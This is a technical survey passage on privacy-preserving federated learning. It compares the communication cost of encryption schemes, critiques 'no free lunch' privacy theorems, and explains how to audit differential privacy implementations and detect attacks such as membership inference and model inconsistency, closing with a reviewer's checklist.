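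*Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) reports that early encrypted systems were impractical because Paillier encryption required too much computation and communication. Packed lattice encryption is much faster. In 2024 measurements by Morona-Mínguez and colleagues, aggregating 1.6 million parameters with threshold BFV or CKKS took 3.9 to 8.7 seconds in total, with 16 or 32 clients.

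Homomorphic encryption's main drawback is the extra traffic. With the CKKS settings in *Encryption-Compatible Clustered Federated Learning via Distributed Expectation-Maximization over Metadata*, a ciphertext holds 8,192 values and takes about 655 kilobytes, 20 times as much as the same values stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers. Those settings leave room for multiplications, so a system that only needs to add values can use smaller encryption parameters.

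Threshold decryption adds to the traffic because, for standard security, the fresh noise that protects the key must have 2¹²⁸ times the variance of the noise it hides. The fresh noise is then 2⁶⁴ times as large, so every number in the ciphertext needs about 64 more bits. Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa (2026), in *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation*, note that this can easily double the data sent. In their protocol, each client encrypts with its own secret key, and the clients track and cancel the encryption errors during decryption. The remaining noise can then be as small as the scheme's ordinary error. The protocol computes only averages and assumes honest-but-curious parties, but it stays secure if the server colludes with all except one of the clients.

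Hybrid encryption moves work from the clients to the server. In the 12-client system from *Federated Learning*, client time per round fell from 17.9 seconds with BFV alone to 12.5 seconds, but server time rose from 0.09 seconds to 97 minutes. Uploads were much smaller, but total traffic only halved because the server still returned large homomorphic ciphertexts.

Packing also affects the communication cost. Nguyen and colleagues encrypted the two layers of their network separately, and each took 524 kilobytes, although the first has 25,088 weights and the second only 320. Joining the weights into one list before encryption would probably have halved the upload.

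Training on secret shares takes far more time and communication, but its traffic is easy to predict. Jin and colleagues measured four combinations of dataset and public network, with top models of about 10,000 to 52,000 parameters. With correlated noise and fixed local networks, traffic per parameter was nearly the same in all four, at about 23 kilobytes for a batch of 128 records. Each batch took roughly 0.6 to 0.75 milliseconds per parameter on a fast local network.

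For a million parameters, which take 4 megabytes as ordinary 32-bit numbers, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Data sent | Where most of the extra work falls |
|---|---|---|
| Masks, 1,024 clients, 16-bit parameters | 3.5 MB per client per round | The server, when clients drop out |
| Paillier, one parameter per ciphertext | 512 MB per client per round | Clients' encryption, and decryption |
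| Packed CKKS, settings as above | 80 MB per client per round | Sending the ciphertexts |
| The same with threshold decryption | Up to about 160 MB per client per round | Sending the ciphertexts, and joint decryption |
| Training one shared layer on secret shares | 23 GB between the servers for every batch | The servers, at every step |

The method in the last row protects much more than a sum of updates, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. Its figures show why the shared part of such a model has to be small. At the measured speed, each batch would also take 10 to 12 minutes.

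### Ways to lower the cost

A builder can lower the ratio √(d/(2ρ))/n by training fewer parameters, allowing a larger privacy budget or using more data. Reducing the trainable parameters from a million to 10,000 cuts the relative noise tenfold and the traffic a hundredfold. One way is to train only a small last layer on top of a public network, as Ruan and colleagues and Jin and colleagues did.

A smaller layer isn't always more accurate. Jin and colleagues also tested EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters, with top models of two sizes. Without privacy, both versions reached about 94% accuracy. With correlated noise and momentum, the results were:

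| Public training data | Parameters in the top model | ε = 1 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | About 27,000 | 78.7% | 80.1% |
| ImageNet | About 52,000 | 73.4% | 82.1% |

The smaller model was better under strong noise, and the larger one was better under weak noise. The two public networks had learned different features, so size may not fully explain this. Still, a builder should compare models at the ε they plan to use, since the best model without noise may not be the best with it. The smaller model also roughly halved the time and traffic.

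Larger batches also help. Suppose 100,000 records go through training 20 times, in batches that everyone knows. Each record contributes 20 times whatever the batch size, so the noise on each batch's gradient sum stays the same. If the batches grow from 1,000 records to 10,000, the noise on the mean gradient falls to a tenth. Training then has a tenth as many steps, so each step usually has to be longer. Even with steps ten times as long, the noise that builds up over training falls by a factor of about three.

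Steps can't keep getting larger, because training eventually becomes unstable. The gain is also smaller when batches are random and secret, since a larger batch gives each record a higher chance of being in it. But with joint sampling, taking a tenth as many steps also cuts the number of noise values needed to a tenth. Jin and colleagues kept their batches at 128 records, so larger ones might improve on their results.

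### What the "no free lunch" theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to prove that privacy must always cost something. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning*, measure leakage by how far an attacker's beliefs move. If B is what the attacker believes about a client's data beforehand, and A is the average belief after seeing the protected updates, the leakage is

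ε_p = √JS(A, B)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. This ε_p is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. An attacker who goes from 50% to 73% sure of a yes-or-no fact has a leakage of 0.17, and one who becomes certain has 0.46. The theorem is

ε_p + C₂ · ε_u ≥ C₁, with C₂ = γ(e^(2ξ) − 1)/(4Δ).

Here ε_u is the loss of utility, such as accuracy, and C₁ is the leakage without protection. The proof has three steps. Protection can reduce leakage only by changing what the attacker believes. It can change those beliefs only by changing the distribution of the updates. Changing that distribution makes the model worse, assuming that most of the protected models are worse than the best one by a measurable gap, Δ.

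The minimum loss that the theorem guarantees can be tiny. The number ξ reflects the most that any update could change the attacker's belief in any possibility. If an update could turn a one-in-a-million guess into near certainty, e^(2ξ) is at least 10¹². The guaranteed minimum loss from removing all leakage is then at most about 3 × 10⁻¹² · Δ/γ, where γ compares the changes to single updates with the change to their average. A loss that small would be impossible to measure unless γ were extremely small. The actual loss may be much higher, but the theorem doesn't show that it is.

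The measure also averages over possible updates and over clients, while differential privacy limits the worst case. Suppose a faulty system publishes a patient's diagnosis in 1% of runs and reveals nothing in the rest. An attacker who starts with a 50% belief in the correct diagnosis ends with an average belief of 50.5%, which gives a leakage of 0.004. The system could satisfy differential privacy only with a δ of at least 0.01, which reviewers should reject. However, Zhang, Gu and colleagues prove that a system is 2ξ-differentially private if no update can change the belief in any possibility by more than a factor of e^ξ.

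Encryption fits the theorem awkwardly. If the server has no key, leakage to it is zero, but the theorem counts the server's inability to read the model as lost utility. Hospitals that hold the key lose nothing. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Trading Off Privacy, Utility and Efficiency in Federated Learning*, correct this by letting the clients use their keys, and find no utility loss for Paillier or secret sharing. They add a term for lost efficiency, ε_e:

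ε_p + (C_d/2) · ε_u + (C_x/2) · ε_e ≥ C₁

where C_d and C_x are constants that depend on the system. This inequality is just the average of two others, one relating privacy to utility and one relating privacy to efficiency, so it doesn't describe a three-way exchange. The efficiency part also assumes that protected parameters usually cost more to send, which is much of what a builder would want it to prove. Secret sharing may not meet that assumption, and the paper gives no efficiency bound for it. The paper also suggests using its leakage bound to choose the size of Paillier's modulus. That choice should depend on how hard the modulus is to factor, which the theorem doesn't consider.

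In *Towards Achieving Near-optimal Utility for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, Zhang, Chen and Yang (2022) add an upper bound on the utility loss and conclude that near-optimal utility is possible for one measure, the squared distance from the best parameters. However, their printed definition subtracts the protected model's squared distance from the unprotected model's. If training finds the best parameters exactly and noise then moves them by 2, the "loss" is 0 − 4 = −4. This counts as an improvement, so a low utility loss under this definition doesn't mean that the protected model is good.

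## Testing the system and recognising its failures

The formulas for noise and cost hold only if the system runs as designed. A team needs to check that the privacy proof covers the protocol as built, that the code does what the proof assumes, and that attacks on the running system reveal no more leakage than the proof allows. A system can pass one check and fail another. For example, Korkmaz and Rao's partial encryption withstood a reconstruction attack, although no proof could cover the noiseless averages that the clients decrypted.

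For the first check, a reviewer can list every value that anyone sees in readable form, including error rates and batch sizes, and find the part of the proof that covers each one. Under Jin and colleagues' definition of output privacy, everything the servers release must be differentially private, including the gradients they publish during training.

### Checking the code

Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, audited 12 open-source privacy libraries and found 13 violations, although they stopped at the first bug in each implementation. Their tool runs a program on two neighbouring datasets and replays the first run's noisy outputs in the second, so any remaining difference must come from the data.

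Suppose a program doubles a count before adding noise, but sets the noise for a sensitivity of 1. With datasets of three and four records, the noise step receives 6 and 8. The gap of 2 exposes the mistake without any statistics. Several of the bugs they found could easily occur in a federated system:

- SmartNoise SDK clipped the data, then computed its result from the unclipped original.
- MOSTLY AI's data generator took two noisy measurements of the same column but counted the privacy cost of only one.
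- Opacus set a training parameter from the exact number of records, which is private when neighbouring datasets differ by adding or removing one.
- Several libraries mishandled "not a number", the value a computer returns for 0/0. Comparisons with it usually come out false, so a rule such as "if the vector is longer than C, shrink it" never applies.

A team can test its clipping and noise code this way before adding encryption. Cryptographic proofs that a party ran the right program cannot replace this testing. Cebere and colleagues point out that such proofs show only that the program matches its description, and the program described may not be differentially private.

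The team can also test the finished protocol by having every client submit an update of zero. The output is then pure noise, and the team can compare its standard deviation with the required value. With a million parameters, the measurement is accurate to about 0.07%, enough to notice if one client in 100 adds no noise. Repeating the test with the maximum number of dropouts shows whether enough noise remains.

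### Turning an attack into a lower bound on ε

An audit is a membership inference attack by a tester who knows the right answers. The tester trains the model many times, adds an artificial record called a canary in half of the runs, and has the attack guess which runs included it. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of runs with the canary that the attack identifies. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of runs without it that the attack wrongly flags. Differential privacy requires TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, and *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) rearranges this to

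ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If the attack has a true-positive rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln 20, or about 3.0. This would disprove a claimed ε of 1, even though the attack misses 80% of the runs with the canary.

This figure doesn't allow for sampling error. With 1,000 runs of each kind, the attack makes 200 correct detections and raises 10 false alarms. The usual 95% limits put the true-positive rate at 17.6% or more and the false-positive rate at 1.8% or less, so the bound falls to about 2.3. With 100 runs of each kind, the same rates give a bound of only 0.8. Even an attack that makes no errors in 5,000 runs of each kind can't show that ε is above about 7.2.

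### Audits that need only one training run

Training a large model thousands of times is rarely practical. In 2023, Thomas Steinke, Milad Nasr and Matthew Jagielski showed how to audit a single training run by adding many canaries at once, and Saeed Mahloujifar and colleagues later tightened the method. Both versions discard information by reducing each canary's result to a yes-or-no guess.

Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026) keep the full scores in *Let's Ask Gauss*. Their auditor sees the noisy gradient at every step and scores each canary by how far the gradient points in its direction. The auditor adds up each canary's scores over the training, and the totals form one bell curve for canaries in the training data and another for those left out. The auditor calculates ε from the distance between the curves and their widths.

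They tested all three methods on an image classifier trained with a claimed ε of 8, then introduced three common mistakes:

| Implementation | True ε | Steinke and colleagues' audit | Mahloujifar and colleagues' audit | Agrawal and colleagues' audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping bound | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
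| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

An audit proves a violation only if its result is above 8. The oldest method missed all three mistakes, including one that nearly tripled ε, while the newest caught them all. However, the newest method assumes that scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, so it may be less reliable for a bug that changes that shape. It also needs the gradients from every step. If the real system keeps these encrypted, the team has to run the audit on a test copy that it can decrypt.

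A failed attack therefore doesn't prove privacy, because the attack may have been weak. In *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025), audits of a model with a claimed ε of 8 gave an average bound of 0.15 with random canaries and 0.39 with carefully designed ones. These bounds are far below 6.65 partly because the audits don't use the gradients. The final model may also leak less than the gradients do, but a low bound can't show whether that is the reason.

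Audits are even less informative when the claimed ε is small. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) reports bounds close to zero at ε = 1 for every type of canary tested, and large differences between runs. A team should therefore first audit a copy of its system with the noise switched off. If the audit finds little leakage there, a low result on the real system is not evidence of privacy.

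### Auditing with artificial clients

*One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023) adapts the one-run approach to client-level privacy. The canaries are clients that send a fixed random vector of the maximum allowed length whenever they take part. After training, the auditor measures the angle between each vector and the final model. With millions of parameters, a random vector is almost perpendicular to any model trained without it, so even a slightly smaller angle shows that the canary influenced the model. The auditor needs only the canaries' vectors and the final model, so the method also works with secure aggregation.

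In a simulation of one noisy sum with a million coordinates and a known ε of 3.0, the estimates of ε averaged 2.96. In a larger test, adding 1,000 canaries to the 341,000 real clients training a word-prediction model had a negligible effect on the model's accuracy.

According to the paper, its estimate isn't a formal bound on the worst case. The estimated ε in Yıldırım and colleagues' experiment has the same limitation. The audit also can't detect faulty clipping, because the canaries' vectors already have the right length. A tester should also send canaries whose vectors are far too long.

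*CANIFE* (2022) audits one round at a time. In one of its tests, the server freezes the model and runs 100 mock rounds, half of them with a canary client.

### How much an exact sum reveals

Some papers treat secure aggregation as sufficient protection, reasoning that the other clients' updates hide each individual one. *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 60 to 90 clients and no added noise. The server sees the exact sum from one round and must decide which of two candidate updates a client sent. It simulates training to learn what the other clients' total usually looks like. Then it subtracts each candidate from the real sum and picks the one whose remainder looks more like that usual total.

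With census data and a model of only 210 parameters, the attack's false-positive and false-negative rates could both be as low as 0.5%. Before allowing for sampling error, this means ε is at least 5.3 for a single round. Increasing the number of clients from 60 to 90 barely helped. The attack made even fewer errors on handwritten digits, where the model had 7,850 parameters.

The other clients' updates do act as noise, but there is too little of it for so many parameters. When there are many clients, the largest possible difference between two updates, measured against this noise, is at least

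2√(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of other clients. A ratio of 1 gives the same protection as one round with a noise multiplier of 1, or an ε of about 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Reaching it takes at least four clients per parameter, which means four million clients for a model with a million parameters.

The test is demanding, because the researchers chose the pair of updates that was easiest to tell apart among thousands, and the server knew both candidates. A real attacker would usually know less, but differential privacy has to hold even in this worst case. However, the server saw only the first round. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) recovers individual updates from the sums over many rounds. It uses the sums and records of how often each client participates to work out who took part in each round.

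Larger groups reduce the average leakage, which *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) measures with information theory. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) argues that the average gives no guarantee about the worst case. Suppose a parameter matters only for one rare word, and only one client has typed that word. Every other client's update is zero at that position, so the sum contains this client's exact value however many others take part.

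### Shared keys and inconsistent models

If all clients hold the same decryption key, a client that intercepts another's upload can read it. Hybrid encryption doesn't prevent this, because the eavesdropper can use the shared homomorphic key to recover the ordinary cipher's key, then decrypt the update with it. A tester can check for this by capturing one client's upload and trying to decrypt it with another client's keys.

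*Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption*, the March 2026 paper that criticised this weakness, proposes two fixes. In one, the client masks the cipher's key before encrypting it, and the server removes the mask under encryption. In the other, the client adds a second layer of encryption that only the server can remove. With 12 clients, neither fix reduced the accuracy of a digit classifier or added much work.

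The fixes stop eavesdroppers, but the clients still share one homomorphic key pair created by a trusted authority. A server that colludes with any client can remove the extra protection and have that client decrypt everyone's updates. Threshold decryption is a more complete fix.

A dishonest server can also defeat secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients. If it gives all but one of them a model designed to produce updates of zero, the sum is the remaining client's update. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) showed that such attacks work against any secure aggregation protocol and with any number of clients. The cryptography still works correctly, so the clearest symptom is that clients in the same round hold different models.

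Comparing models before training can reveal a server that sends different models to different clients. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), each client receives a short authentication code for the model from several intermediate servers and stops if the codes differ. Clients can't compare codes this way when the model is secret-shared, so in *NOMAI* (2026), committees that hold shares of the model compute a random combination of the differences between their copies and check that it is zero. Neither check detects a server that sends the same manipulated model to everyone.

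Noise drawn by the clients limits the damage in both cases. Clients whose updates are zero still add their portions of noise, so the remaining client keeps its differential privacy guarantee for that round. Noise drawn by the server does not protect the clients from the server.

### Accounting mistakes

The stated ε is too low if the accounting assumes secret random sampling that didn't happen. According to *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, choosing clients by independent random draws isn't feasible in real federated systems. The error is present if the privacy calculation includes a sampling rate but the training code takes records in a fixed order, or other parties know who is in each batch.

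The remedy is to recalculate ε from the number of times each record or client takes part. In the correct version of Agrawal and colleagues' experiment, each record enters about 205 of the 2,500 batches. If an attacker knew which batches, the exact Gaussian formula would give an ε of about 37 instead of 8.

Teams also leave tuning runs out of the privacy budget. If a report describes a search over many settings but gives the ε of only one run, the team probably made this mistake. The team should tune on public data or count every run, including runs whose models it never publishes.

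Unequal weights can let a client exceed the limit on its influence. *Fed-IGTD* (2026) adds up clipped updates with equal weights, so adding or removing a client moves the sum by at most the clipping bound, however many records the client has. The paper gives the same limit for a client that changes its update, but such a change can move the sum by twice the bound.

Suppose five hospitals weight their updates by number of records, and one has 60% of all records. That hospital can move the average by 0.6 times the clipping bound, compared with 0.2 under equal weights. Noise set for equal weights is then three times too small, and an intended ε of 4.4 for one round becomes about 17. A reviewer should look for code that multiplies updates by record counts after clipping them. The team can fix this by using equal weights, clipping after weighting, or setting the noise for the largest weight it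 allows.

### Harmful updates that nobody can inspect

Without encryption, a server can reject an update that looks wrong, but secure aggregation removes this option. One client in 100 can ruin the model by multiplying its update by 1,000, and the server sees only a strange total. Yıldırım and colleagues note that honest clients with poor or biased data can also make the model worse. The researchers' noisy inspections can show that the model is deteriorating, but not which clients are responsible.

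Asking clients to clip their updates doesn't solve this, because the server can't check whether they did. A client that skips clipping loses its own privacy guarantee without weakening anyone else's, but it can make the shared model worse for everyone.

Zero-knowledge proofs resolve part of the conflict. They let a client prove to the server that its hidden update meets a condition without revealing anything else about the update. In *RoFL* (2021), each client commits to its parameters so that it can't change them later. It then proves either that no parameter exceeds a limit or that the length of the whole update, as a vector, is within a bound. With 262,000 parameters, the server needs 19–20 seconds per client, or more than five hours for 1,000 clients unless it spreads the work over several machines.

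*RoFL* can save time by checking a random sample of the parameters. It assumes that a harmful update must exceed the limit in at least 0.5% of its parameters, in which case about 3,700 checks reduce the chance of missing it to one in 100 million. But a client that hides an enormous value in a single parameter would escape detection about 98.6% of the time.

When a proof fails, *RoFL* stops the whole aggregation, so one dishonest client can block training. EIFFeL, a protocol from 2022, instead leaves out clients whose proofs fail and sums the remaining updates. It can also check conditions other than length, but each client's work grows with the square of the number of clients.

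*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and colleagues, 2025) also removes offenders, but keeps the work for ordinary clients nearly independent of the group's size. It needs three rounds of messages, compared with 9 to 13 for an earlier protocol with 1,000 clients.

The proof must be about the same numbers that enter the sum, or a client could prove that one update is short and submit another. *Armadillo* uses commitments to link the proof to the submitted update. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) instead ties its proofs directly to the encrypted updates.

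### What a length proof leaves open

A short update can still be harmful. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that malicious clients can submit any values within the permitted range. If 10 of 100 clients send the same harmful vector of length 1, they move the average by 0.1 in every round, while honest updates partly cancel each other out. A proof that an update is short also doesn't show that the client trained on real data.

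Distributed noise also makes it harder to check that clients have clipped their updates. Suppose 100 clients train a million-parameter model with a clipping bound of 1 and a noise multiplier of 1. Each client's portion of noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 per parameter, so its total length is about 100. A server that checks the noisy update has to allow this length, so a client that leaves out its noise could send an update 100 times too long. The client should therefore prove that its update was within the clipping bound before noise was added. It also has to prove that it drew the noise correctly, for example with the public coin tosses in Biswas and Cormode's scheme.

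Adding these checks can also invalidate a protocol's security proof. Ma and colleagues found that some earlier protocols had no proof of their claimed privacy against a malicious server once input checks were added. *Armadillo* assumes an honest-but-curious server but allows clients to behave arbitrarily.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. Who can see each readable value, and which part of the proof covers it?
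2. Does ε protect a record or a client, and does it hold against the other participants as well as outsiders?
3. Does enough noise remain after the worst permitted combination of dropouts and collusion?
4. Is the noise safe from floating-point attacks, and is the modulus large enough to prevent wrap-around?
5. Do the training logs show the same sampling and number of steps as the privacy calculation?
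6. Does the budget include every run on private data?
7. Which parties would have to collude to decrypt a single update?
8. How do clients check that they all received the same model?
9. What limits the influence of a dishonest client, including through the weights?
10. Did the audit detect the leakage in a copy without noise?
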